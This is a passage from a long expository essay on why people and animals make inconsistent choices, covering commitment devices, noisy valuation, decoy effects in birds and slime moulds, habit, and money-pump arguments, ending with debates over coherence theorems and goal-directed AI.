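Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested such a device with a bank in the Philippines. Its staff approached smokers in the street and offered a random selection of them a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. The smoker then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned his money if he passed and gave it to charity if he failed or didn't turn up.

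Eleven per cent of the smokers opened an account, depositing an average of 550 pesos ($11), about a fifth of a month's income. In a surprise test after a year, when nobody had money at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which 9% to 15% had quit. The range depends on how one counts people who missed the test. The lower end is easier to believe, because only about 4% of those who received the offer both opened an account and passed at six months.

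Of the smokers who signed up for the device, 66% did not quit and lost their deposits. They may have overrated their willpower, or known the odds and thought a serious attempt was worth the money. They had deposited less than those who quit, and several said that they had at least cut down. *When Commitment Fails* reports similar results for a savings plan in which clients on low incomes chose their own instalments and the penalty for missing them. Average savings rose a lot, but 55% of the clients defaulted and paid the penalty, perhaps because they had set it too low to hold them to the plan.

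In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019, final version 2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues doubt that signing up shows self-knowledge at all. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option could never pay more than the first, but 49% chose it. When the target was 8 visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, and when it was 16, 32% did.

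The economists also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only to members who went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Depending on the limit, between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, and no view about how often people should exercise explains both choices. Members who expected to go well over the limit were almost as likely to accept it as those who expected to stay under it, so expecting to stay under it anyway can't be the only reason people accepted. Carrera and colleagues also checked whether people had confused the two contracts or stopped paying attention, and neither explained the result. They conclude that many people have only a vague sense of what such a contract is worth to them, so much of the demand is noise.

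They also measured self-control by asking members to forecast their visits and say how much they would pay to receive a reward for each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would pay $10, the other $2 is the value she puts on getting herself to go more often. On average, members would pay between $1.78 and $3.00 for each additional visit they got themselves to make. Members' actual β was estimated at 0.55, but they behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. Someone with those values would expect the form to be worth −6 + 8.4 = 2.4 on the day, but it would actually be worth −6 + 5.5 = −0.5.

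Members with a stronger bias, or more awareness of it, were no more likely to sign a contract. On average, signing left people worse off by $8 to $19, depending on the target. Many missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off visits early in the month and crammed them in at the end. A plain reward for each visit, offered to everyone, would have raised attendance by the same amount with less waste.

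Augenblick and colleagues found a better match between bias and commitment, since the students who were present-biased about work were the ones who chose to make their early plans more binding. But only 59% of students wanted this when it was free, little more than the half expected if they had chosen at random, and few would pay for it. The evidence that people seek commitment because they understand themselves is therefore weak. The smoking result doesn't depend on that evidence, because the bank chose at random who got the offer, and more of those people quit than of those who didn't get it, whatever their reasons for signing.

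Commitment devices are coherence mechanisms that people have to choose, and they seem to choose them about as inconsistently as they choose other things.

### Who decides whether a plan was worth keeping?

Some broken plans are clearly changes of mind in response to new information. A woman who plans to run on Tuesday might stay at home because the pavements have iced over, and on Monday she would have agreed with that decision. But if she stays at home because she is tired after work, as she is every Tuesday, she could have foreseen that when she made the plan.

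The formula for present bias doesn't determine which of her judgements is right. She values filling in the form at 2 on Monday and −1 on Tuesday, and her arithmetic is correct on both days. Economists usually treat the judgement she made when planning as the right one. Carrera and colleagues estimate that a gym visit brings $9.66 of later benefits, of which a person with a β of 0.55 takes only about $5.30 into account when deciding whether to go. They count the remaining $4 or so as harm people do to themselves.

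There is a reasonable case for this. On Monday, the woman favours filling in the form on Tuesday, and on Wednesday, when the 10 arrives, she will be glad she did. She objects only on Tuesday, but that is also the only day she feels the effort, and people who plan ahead can demand too much of themselves. In the Würzburg study, perfectionists felt more conflict about their desires and tried to resist more of them. Some of them would probably have been better off giving in to a desire such as taking a nap.

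An observer who backs whichever choice looks healthier is substituting his own goals for those of the person choosing. She is the one entitled to say which choice she wants, but her answer changes from day to day, so no single answer can settle the question. Her later behaviour is better evidence. Someone who has changed her mind about running will stop planning to run, so if she makes the same plan every Monday and breaks it every Tuesday, she has a conflict she hasn't resolved. Philosophers also dispute whether anyone can freely act against a judgement she still holds as she acts.

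Carrera and colleagues reminded a randomly chosen group of gym members how often they had been going and told them that members tended to overestimate their future visits. The group lowered their forecasts, but on average they became willing to pay more to make themselves go. If they had simply lost interest in exercise, the reminder should have made them less willing to pay.

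## Why inconsistency arises: evidence from models, brains and animals

The gym members who became willing to pay to make themselves exercise were failing to meet a goal they still held. Present bias gives a formula for that kind of conflict, but it doesn't explain what in a person produces it. It also can't explain why a student picks a different gamble when asked the same question again. Psychologists, economists and biologists have proposed several other causes, including random errors in the brain, old habits, and rules of thumb that usually work well. Experiments can partly separate these causes, because each should produce inconsistency in different circumstances.

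### Imprecise values

People who glance at two clouds of dots can easily tell 10 dots from 20 but often can't tell 100 from 110, because their accuracy depends mostly on the ratio between the numbers. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) suggest that people judge sums of money in much the same way when they decide intuitively instead of doing the arithmetic.

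In their model, an amount X leaves a mental impression r, which is a random draw from a bell curve:

r ~ N(log X, ν²).

Because of the logarithm, the impressions of $10 and $20 are as far apart on average as those of $100 and $200. The noise, ν, makes the same amount leave a slightly different impression each time. The person combines her impression with her experience of what such sums usually are. If the logarithms of those sums have a standard deviation of σ, her best guess moves only a fraction w of the way from the usual amount towards her impression, where

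w = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

Suppose she can have an amount C for certain or a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. If she makes the best use of her impressions, she takes the gamble with probability

Φ[(log(X/C) − (1/w) log(1/p)) / (√2 ν)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

Khaw and colleagues fitted this formula to a participant in a 1951 experiment who repeatedly decided whether to pay five cents for an even chance of a larger prize. With their values (σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07), she would accept the bet 6% of the time for a 9-cent prize, 31% for 10 cents, 68% for 11 cents and 91% for 12 cents. The noise makes her inconsistent and also makes her look cautious, because she usually turns down the 10-cent prize, which is a fair bet. In standard theory, caution about such tiny bets would imply absurd caution about large ones.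 The model avoids this because only the ratio of the prize (X) to the price (C) matters.

To test that prediction, the economists gave 20 Columbia students several hundred choices each between a guaranteed sum, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a larger one. If the model is right, multiplying both amounts by the same number shouldn't change how often a student gambles. For 19 of the 20 students, the data favoured this rule over a model with a separate curve for each guaranteed sum. But students accepted gambles with prizes above about $50 less often than the model predicted. An earlier experiment by Holt and Laury, with real prizes of hundreds of dollars, also found that people became more cautious as the stakes rose, so the rule may hold only for modest sums.

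The model also predicts that people who choose more erratically should look more cautious, since the same noise causes both. Khaw and colleagues found this among their students. Garcia and co-authors replicated the result and also found that people who judged numbers less precisely chose more randomly. Gerhardt and co-authors made people more cautious by giving them something else to keep in mind, and Frydman and Jin made choices less random by narrowing the range of payoffs. A stable taste for risk wouldn't explain why either change in conditions affected people's choices.

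Imprecision of this kind causes inconsistency mainly when the options are nearly equal in value, so it does little harm. Someone who turns down the 11-cent prize gives up half a cent on average. Imprecision could explain why the Los Angeles students wavered mainly on the hard questions, but not why so many of them said they had switched on purpose. It also wouldn't explain the cycles made up entirely of fast choices.

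### Difficulty without risk

A person can know every amount exactly and still be unsure what a gamble is worth to her. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked participants how sure they were that their decisions were best for them. Less certain participants responded less to changes in the odds, as if they treated a 10% chance and a 90% chance as more alike than they are. This resembles the pull towards the usual amount in Khaw and colleagues' model, except that here people can report their own imprecision.

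If people misvalue lotteries because the values are hard to work out, they should make the same errors when there is no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*. For example, suppose ten of a hundred boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty. A lottery pays whatever is in one random box, while its riskless "mirror" always pays the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50. Anyone who can do the sum should value the mirror at $2.50. But participants tended to overvalue mirrors with few full boxes and undervalue mirrors with many, much as they did with lotteries.

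In a reply, Banki, Simonsohn and co-authors reported that this pattern came largely from participants who had made mistakes on questions about the instructions. This is a serious objection, because someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value the two alike even if a real attitude to risk explains her answers. Complexity can cause misunderstanding, but misunderstanding would be a much less general explanation than the one Oprea proposed. His experiment still shows that researchers can't treat every odd valuation of a gamble as a preference about risk.

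Brain scans offer some evidence that inconsistency arises while the brain is working out values, and not only when the hand moves. In *The Neural Computation of Inconsistent Choice Behavior* (2019), Kurtz-David and colleagues scanned people as they chose from budget lines much like those in the Dutch study, and measured how much each choice added to a person's inconsistency. During choices that added more, activity was stronger in areas that also tracked the value of the chosen option, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. But this correlation can't show whether activity there causes the inconsistency, because harder choices may both engage these areas more and produce more errors.

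### Values that depend on the other options

The brain may also value each option relative to whatever else is available. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so a cell that used one fixed scale for everything from a biscuit to a house would fire at almost the same rate for two different biscuits. Cells in the visual system deal with a similar problem by adjusting to the overall brightness or contrast of a scene. Neuroscientists call this normalisation, and some think the brain treats value the same way.

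Take two options worth 10 and 8. In a simple version of the theory, the brain adds the values together with a constant, say 2, which makes 20. It then divides each value by that total, giving signals of 0.5 and 0.4. Finally, random noise affects each signal, and the person takes the option with the stronger one. In general, the signal for option i before the noise is

vᵢ/(s + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where the v's are the values and s is the constant.

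Adding a third option worth 6 raises the total to 26 and lowers the signals for the first two options to 0.38 and 0.31. Their ratio doesn't change, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08 while the noise stays the same. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the signal for the worse of the two comes out stronger 14% of the time instead of 8%. A third option that nobody wants can therefore make people worse at choosing between the other two.

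Extra options do change people's choices, though not always in this way. The best-known example is the decoy effect. Suppose one beer is better and another is cheaper. Adding a third that costs more than both and falls between them in quality makes people more likely to buy the better beer. This violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make any of the original options more popular.

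Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, looked for the decoy effect in 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in Alberta. The birds fed from artificial flowers, which were wells of sugar water with coloured rings around them:

| Flower | Nectar (microlitres) | Sugar | Energy gained (joules per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 | 40% | 81.9 |
| Competitor | 45 | 30% | 92.0 |
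| Decoy | 10 | 35% | 59.5 |

The decoy had less nectar and less sugar than the target, but it was sweeter than the competitor. Each bird made at least 150 choices between the target and competitor with the decoy present, and at least 150 without it. The decoy increased the birds' relative preference for the competitor, although the biologists had expected it to make the target more popular, as decoys do with people. Seven of the 16 birds violated regularity, six of them by choosing the competitor more often after the decoy appeared.

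Bateson (2002), in *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, found a similar shift in eight starlings that pecked at lights for food. One light always gave four pellets, another gave two or eight, and a third gave one or ten, with each light averaging four. Overall, the birds violated neither transitivity nor regularity, but they preferred their favourite to their second choice more strongly when all three lights were on.

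Both experiments suggest that birds compare options with one another instead of giving each a fixed value. But they don't support simple normalisation, which predicts that a third option should weaken the preference between the other two, because in both species the preference became stronger.

Such effects can occur without a brain. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2011) offered foods that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit to the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell. Slime moulds avoid light, so they had to trade food quality against exposure to light. Their choices between pairs were transitive, but adding a third, inferior food changed their preference between the original two.

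### Hunger as a rival explanation

People can be told what their options are, but animals have to learn by trying them. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argued in *State-dependent decisions cause apparent violations of rationality in animal choice* (2004) that learning this way can mislead researchers into thinking animals' choices are irrational. Animals that spend part of their training on a poor option get less food, so they may be hungrier when they choose, and hungry animals may sensibly want different things. In the researchers' experiments with starlings, a decoy changed the birds' choices when it also changed how much they had eaten, but not when that difference was removed.

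The same explanation might apply to the hummingbirds. A bird that visited flowers at random would have gained energy about 11% more slowly with the decoys present (an average of 77.8 joules per second instead of 87.0). Hungrier birds might then favour the flower with the most energy, which was the competitor, and their preference did shift towards it. But the birds visited about every ten minutes and could drink from as many flowers as they liked each time, so they could have made up the difference. Their choices alone don't show whether they did.

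Hunger can also affect how consistent choices are. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between pairs of foods such as apple, sweet potato and white bread. They chose more consistently when hungry. After one monkey, Ada, had eaten her fill, several of her preferences formed cycles. Perhaps she cared too little about the differences between the foods to choose carefully.

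Many animals rank options consistently. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male fruit flies ranked females from different inbred lines in one transitive order, and following this order gave them more offspring. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that these worms, which have 302 neurons, choose food as if maximising a utility function, based on GARP, the test economists use to check whether shoppers' choices are consistent.

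Yet the same species can have cyclic preferences. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The biologists attribute these choices to effects within single sensory neurons. They had adjusted the doses until they found a combination that reliably produced the cycle, so the experiment shows that a simple nervous system can produce cycles, but not that it often does.

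### Habits and plans

People also contradict themselves because they have more than one way of deciding. Psychologists distinguish planning, in which an animal works out what an action will lead to, from habit, in which it repeats whatever has worked before. The two usually agree, but they can conflict because they learn at different speeds.

Suppose a woman's usual drive to work takes 20 minutes and the alternative takes 25. Roadworks then lengthen the usual route to 35 minutes. If she plans, she can switch as soon as she hears about the roadworks. A simple model of habit instead keeps a running estimate and corrects it by, say, a tenth of the error after each trip:

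new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (latest time − old estimate).

The estimate is 21.5 minutes after one slow journey and 24.1 after three. It passes 25 only after the fourth, so someone driving by habit loses ten minutes a day for four days. If she knew about the roadworks all along, she was acting against her own judgement, though she may not have been thinking about it while driving.

In the standard experiment on habit, Christopher Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar unappealing by pairing it with illness. Rats with little training pressed less, but rats with much more training kept pressing. The evidence in people is weaker. De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce habits in the laboratory by giving people extra training, and failed each time. These results leave open how much everyday inconsistency comes from habits, but don't show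 that people lack them, since a few days in a laboratory may be too short to form one.

Even careful planners need defaults, because nobody has time to reconsider every purchase. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, a 2024 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives the example of a shopper who compares two cereals thoroughly, picks the muesli and then keeps buying it. Over the following months, its boxes shrink and its price goes up. One week she compares the cereals again and switches to the granola. Neither the cereals nor her tastes have changed since the week before, when she bought the muesli, so her last two choices conflict.

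She could avoid the conflict by never reconsidering, but she would keep buying the worse cereal. She could also compare the cereals every week using a quick rule, such as always taking the one with the better ingredients. That would make her consistent, but she would ignore the price. Comparing them thoroughly every week would avoid both problems, but it would take time she could put to better use.

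### The cost of checking

A person could also look for inconsistencies by comparing her beliefs in pairs, and Arkes and colleagues calculate how much work this would take. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n beliefs, so someone who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each has 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs to compare. At one second a pair, checking them all would take about 156 eight-hour days, and by then many of the beliefs would have changed.

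Beliefs can conflict as a group even when every pair is compatible, so checking pairs isn't enough. For example, someone might believe that Anna or Ben has the key, that Anna doesn't have it and that Ben doesn't have it. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. If a set of beliefs concerns n separate yes-or-no questions, checking it by brute force means going through 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers, which is 1,024 for ten questions and more than a billion for thirty. Doubling the number of questions squares the number of combinations, whereas doubling the number of beliefs only roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

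Checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent is NP-hard in general, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case. Many sets are still easy to check, and there are much better methods than brute force. Arkes and colleagues add that probabilistic reasoning in large networks of beliefs is also NP-hard, and that approximate answers can be just as hard to find. So no mind or machine with ordinary limits can count on finding every conflict among its beliefs.

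The argument that consistency is hard to check is weaker for preferences than for beliefs. Someone who scores each of 3,000 options and always picks the higher-scoring one will never have cyclic preferences, and doesn't have to check for them. A computer can also search a list of purchases for GARP violations quite quickly. Checking is harder for people because they don't have such a list in their heads. They make many comparisons only when they need to, and they may consider different features each time. The difficulty of checking therefore helps explain why conflicts between preferences persist, but not why they arise.

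### Accuracy against coherence

*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* goes further and argues that people with limited time and attention often have to accept some incoherence in order to decide well. One of its examples is a woman who is buying an automatic car and cares first about price and then about safety:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
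| Safety rating (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

If she always takes the cheaper car, her choices will be transitive, but she will give up any amount of safety to save a dollar. So she decides to choose by safety whenever the prices differ by less than $1,000. She now prefers A to B, because A is safer and costs only $400 more, and B to C, because B is safer and costs only $800 more. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she prefers C to A, and her preferences form a cycle. Tversky designed his five gambles to produce cycles in much the same way.

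A better rule would be to value each star at $500. She would then rank A first, C second and B third, take account of both price and safety every time, and never have a cycle, however many cars she considered. But real cars differ in dozens of ways, and she would have to put a price on each difference. The example therefore shows that a quick improvement to a crude rule can make it less coherent, not that better decisions always require incoherence. Thorstad claims only that the trade-off is common, and acknowledges that a simpler rule is sometimes also more accurate.

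A mathematical result seems to contradict him. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to rain tomorrow and a 40% chance to no rain. Her probabilities add up to 110%. The nearest coherent pair, 65% and 35%, is more accurate whether or not it rains, by a common measure of error that adds up the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it rains, the correction reduces her error from 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 to 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245. If it stays dry, her error falls from 0.85 to 0.845.

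Thorstad replies that this compares finished forecasts and leaves out how people produce them. Correcting two probabilities is easy once they are side by side. But a forecaster who wanted to be sure of never contradicting herself might have to use one simple method for everything, and she could lose far more accuracy that way than the 0.005 she gains here. The result still matters when someone has already found a conflict between her probabilities and can correct it easily, because she loses no accuracy by doing so.

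The paper also appeals to a difference between species. *Accuracy and Coherence*, Thorstad's short version of the argument, describes humans as by far the least coherent creatures on the planet and says that "an incoherent rat is a noteworthy scientific finding". If sophisticated creatures are less coherent, incoherence may be a side effect of more sophisticated thinking. This comparison is the weakest part of his case. Slime moulds and worms, among the simplest organisms biologists have tested, can both be inconsistent. Bateson and colleagues wrote in 2002 that the few tests of rational choice in animals up to then had all found violations, including in honeybees and grey jays. Humans may also seem less coherent partly because researchers can ask them about gambles, probabilities and the distant future, which gives them many more ways to contradict themselves.

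### Good policies that look like cycles

Choices can form a cycle without any error. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that an animal whose choices maximize its chances of surviving and reproducing can choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. This happens because an option it rejects now may still be useful later.

A smaller example than theirs shows how. A bird has two units of energy in reserve and has to get through two days. It uses one unit a day and dies if it runs out. There are three places where it might feed, and a successful day at any of them brings in two units:

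| Place | Chance of finding food each day | Chance that a predator kills it each day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% |
| B | 65% | 5% |
| C | 95% | 6% |

None of these places is better than another in every respect. Suppose that the bird can reach only two of them, and that it can choose again between the same two on the second day. The next table shows its chance of surviving both days, depending on where it goes first, if it makes the best choice on the second day:

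| Places within reach | Survival if it starts at the first place | Survival if it starts at the second place | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80.9% | 82.3% | B |
| B and C | 88.4% | 89.0% | C |
| A and C | 94.7% | 93.5% | A |

When C is within reach, the bird can risk spending the first day at A, where there are no predators. If it finds nothing, it will be down to its last unit, but C will almost certainly feed it the next day. B is a much less reliable fallback, so when the choice is between A and B, the bird does better to start at B, while it can still survive a day without food. When it can't reach A, it faces predators wherever it goes, so the extra food at C is worth slightly more danger.

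The bird consistently chooses the plan that gives it the best chance of survival. An observer who recorded only its first choices would see a cycle, because they would miss that starting at A with C as a fallback is a different plan from starting at A with B as a fallback, just as taking the last apple is different from taking one of two. In Houston and colleagues' own model, energy reserves can reach 40 units, and according to Arkes and colleagues the cycle appears when the animal has between 15 and 38. The same animal with fuller reserves has transitive preferences.

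Time can have a similar effect. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, which describes later work by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose house A would earn her £20,000 in four months, and house B £35,000 in ten. If she could otherwise earn £2,000 a month, the six extra months on house B cost her £12,000 and bring in an extra £15,000, so she should buy B. But if more profitable houses often come up for sale, and her time is worth £4,000 a month, those six months cost her £24,000, so she should buy A. The prospect of other houses can therefore reverse her choice between A and B, even if none of those others is for sale today.

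These models show that good policies can look inconsistent, but they don't establish that most human inconsistency comes from good policies. They apply poorly to the laboratory experiments on gambles. In those experiments, the options disappear once a participant has chosen, so a gamble she turned down can't help her later, and only a few choices, picked at random, count for money.

### Mistakes and the price of limited means

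Only some of these causes make inconsistency a mistake. The bird and the developer aren't making one, because their choices already fit a single aim. For the other causes, it depends on whether the person could have avoided the conflict and been better off by her own standards, even after spending the time and attention needed to avoid it.

Someone who wavers between two nearly equal gambles usually passes this test, because calculating more carefully might save her half a cent but would take time worth more than that. It is also reasonable for the shopper to stick with her cereal rather than think about it every week, provided that she reconsiders before the difference becomes large. But the woman who keeps driving into roadworks she knows about is making a mistake out of habit, since a moment's thought before she sets off would save her ten minutes, even if relying on habit is sensible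 on most mornings.

Limited mental resources also don't excuse the man with two credit cards, who could find his conflict without searching millions of pairs of beliefs. Context effects are harder to judge. Comparing options with one another may be the best a brain with limited precision can do, but someone who pays more for a beer because of a decoy could ask herself which of the other two beers she would buy if the decoy weren't there.

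Computational limits give people a good reason not to look for every conflict, but a much weaker reason to keep one they have already found. If any of the Ohio students understood a conflict on the screen, still agreed with the rule, and left the conflict alone when it would have been easy to fix, they were making a mistake by their own standards.

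## The money-pump argument and the attempts to test it

An Ohio student who left a conflict on the screen lost almost nothing. She might lose more elsewhere, because anyone who knew about the conflict could trade against her, as the dean did with the job candidate who paid $60 to get back the contract she started with. Philosophers use such stories to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have often drawn a more practical conclusion, that incoherent agents lose out and capable ones will therefore become coherent. That conclusion needs evidence that people actually lose, and for a long time hardly anyone looked for it.

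### The argument and its premises

Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences runs roughly as follows:

1. A person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. Whoever prefers one thing to another would give up something, however little, to get it.
3. So someone could make her a series of offers, all of which she knows about in advance, that leads her by her own preferences to pay for something she could have kept for nothing.
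4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for nothing.
5. Preferences that would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation.

The second premise deals with people who try to escape the money pump by refusing to pay for any trade. If the candidate wouldn't pay a penny to exchange contract C for contract B, it is hard to see in what sense she prefers B.

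The fifth premise makes the argument about rationality rather than likely losses. Gustafsson thinks that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whether she happens to meet a crooked dean, so it doesn't matter how rare such deans are. He says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. A survey of real losses therefore couldn't refute him, but his argument also gives no reason to expect people with cyclic preferences to be poorer than anyone else.

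### Seeing the loss coming

The dean's original scheme works on a candidate who treats each offer as if it were the last. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the third, where she would pay to exchange the associate professorship (B) for the full professorship (A). Accepting the second offer would therefore lead her back to A, $60 poorer. She would rather keep the assistant professorship (C), so she will refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between C and A. She pays $20 for C, which she prefers, and stops there.

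Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this scheme and replaces it with another, the upfront money pump. The candidate again holds A and knows what is coming, but now she hears each offer only if she has refused the one before:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | She keeps A and pays the dean $20 to go away | She hears the second offer |
| Second | She exchanges A for B | She hears the third offer |
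| Third | She exchanges A for C | She keeps A |

At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means ending up with C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer then means ending up with B, and she prefers A to B even at a cost of $20. So the foresight that saved her from the first scheme leads her to pay the dean at once, although she could have refused all three offers and kept A for nothing.

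Backward reasoning is controversial when it relies on what someone would do after an irrational choice, since a person who has just chosen irrationally has less reason to trust herself to choose well later. The upfront version largely avoids this problem because the candidate ends the series of trades by accepting the first offer. Gustafsson only has to assume that she trusts herself at points she could reach without choosing irrationally.

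She might object that the dean has misdescribed her options. Perhaps she prefers A minus $20 to B in general, but not when she could have had A for free. This is like saying that taking the last apple differs from taking one of two. Gustafsson replies that two outcomes count as different only if a rational person may care about the difference, and he thinks it irrational to care about a missed opportunity for its own sake, because it is a sunk cost. But some of the Bonn subjects may have dreaded learning what another gamble would have paid, which is a concern of the same kind, and it isn't obvious that they were irrational. So the argument depends partly on a view about what is worth caring about, much as Sen said any test of consistency must.

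Another worry is that the argument might count everyone as irrational. Suppose a person gets an endless series of offers. Each adds a little money to what she already has, but if she accepts them all, she must give everything back and pay a fine. Each offer looks worth accepting, so she seems bound to lose even if her preferences are coherent. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require her to accept every offer, because if she expected to accept all the later ones, she would see that accepting the first leads to the fine, and would refuse it.

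### Sticking to a plan

A simpler way for the candidate to escape the upfront scheme is to decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then refuse them. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It is difficult at the third offer, where she has to turn down C even though she prefers it to the contract she has.

Gustafsson examines six accounts of how such resolve might work and finds none a convincing defence of cyclic preferences. If she turns down C while still preferring it, she acts against her own preference, which he considers irrational. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she escapes the dean by giving up her cycle, as the argument requires. If the plan makes her unable to accept later offers, she has an option that wasn't in the original problem, and the dean could design a new scheme in which that option costs too much to be worth taking.

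His objection to acting against a preference depends on the rule that only the options still open should matter when we judge a choice. By the time the candidate reaches the third offer, she has already avoided paying the $20, so she can't count that as a reason for turning down C. A defender of resolute choice instead judges the whole plan, which leaves the candidate with A and all her money. Neither argument is conclusive. But whether or not resolve is rational, an agent with enough of it avoids the money pump, so the practical conclusion also needs the assumption that incoherent agents can't or won't keep to their plans. For people, the evidence from gyms and savings accounts makes that assumption quite plausible.

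### People who can't rank their options

Someone who can't say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the panda has a gap in her preferences instead of a cycle, and showing that gaps are dangerous takes a separate argument. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, disputes the idea that mathematicians have already supplied one. AI researchers have often cited "coherence theorems" to support the prediction that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, on the grounds that any other agent will end up with dominated options. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them establishes this claim about other agents.

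The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit some expected utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions on gambles. It doesn't involve losses. Some other results do, but they apply only to beliefs. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance should be willing to pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 40p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, so she would pay £1.10 for a certain £1. That is a good reason to fix her probabilities, but it doesn't restrict what she can want. The complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

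A trader can exploit gaps in someone's preferences. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make her prefer it, though an extra dollar would decide her choice between two identical pots of money. If she holds the egg and a dollar, she might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar.

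But nothing forces her to make the second swap, and Thornley proposes a rule that would stop her, which is never to choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Following this rule never requires her to act against a preference, provided that she knows what offers are coming and her preferences contain no cycles. She gives up the egg and the dollar only because she can get the album, which she does not consider worse. When she is offered the second swap, the rule lets her keep the album.

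The same rule would be harder on the job candidate. Once she has turned down B in the upfront scheme, she may not take C, because she likes it less than B. The rule saves her money, but only by making her keep A when she prefers C. Unlike a person with a gap in her preferences, a person with a cycle can protect herself only by acting against a preference.

Gustafsson has a longer scheme that is meant to exploit people with gaps in their preferences. Such people will sensibly avoid any path that might leave them worse off and can't leave them better off, and a trader can arrange the paths so that paying at the start is the cautious choice. Gustafsson acknowledges that the scheme would fail if rationality required people to keep to a plan whenever they have no preference against it, but he doesn't think rationality requires this. Once the option of having both the egg and the dollar is gone,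 he sees nothing irrational in taking the egg alone.

He may be right that rationality would allow her to take it. But the prediction about capable agents requires more than that, because an agent that is permitted to lose a dollar can also decline to. Thornley's rule is easy to state and an agent loses nothing by following it, so there seems to be little reason to expect capable agents to fill all the gaps in their preferences just to avoid being exploited. To follow the rule, people would need to remember what they have turned down, and they often don't. This criticism doesn't affect Gustafsson's argument that cyclic preferences are irrational, because that argument doesn't assume completeness, though most of his arguments for the other conditions do.

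### A utility function for every twitch

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has raised a different objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else. If every sequence of actions is coherent under some description, the demand for coherence seems to rule out no behaviour.

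Grace replies that an agent's coherence depends on what it actually wants, which an observer's most charitable description may get wrong. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then pays $2 more to add morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could say that the program likes this exact sequence of purchases. But if the program wants to get its user good memberships and save money, it has a reason by its own standards to change, because it treated mornings as worth at least $2 when adding them and at most $1 when giving them up.

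Grace also compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from the outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agree. Similarly, a conflict inside an agent makes some future behaviour more likely, even if it makes none impossible. Grace expects an agent that resolves its inconsistencies to end up with values close to those it started with. A creature that has been treating a red ball as worth anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire.

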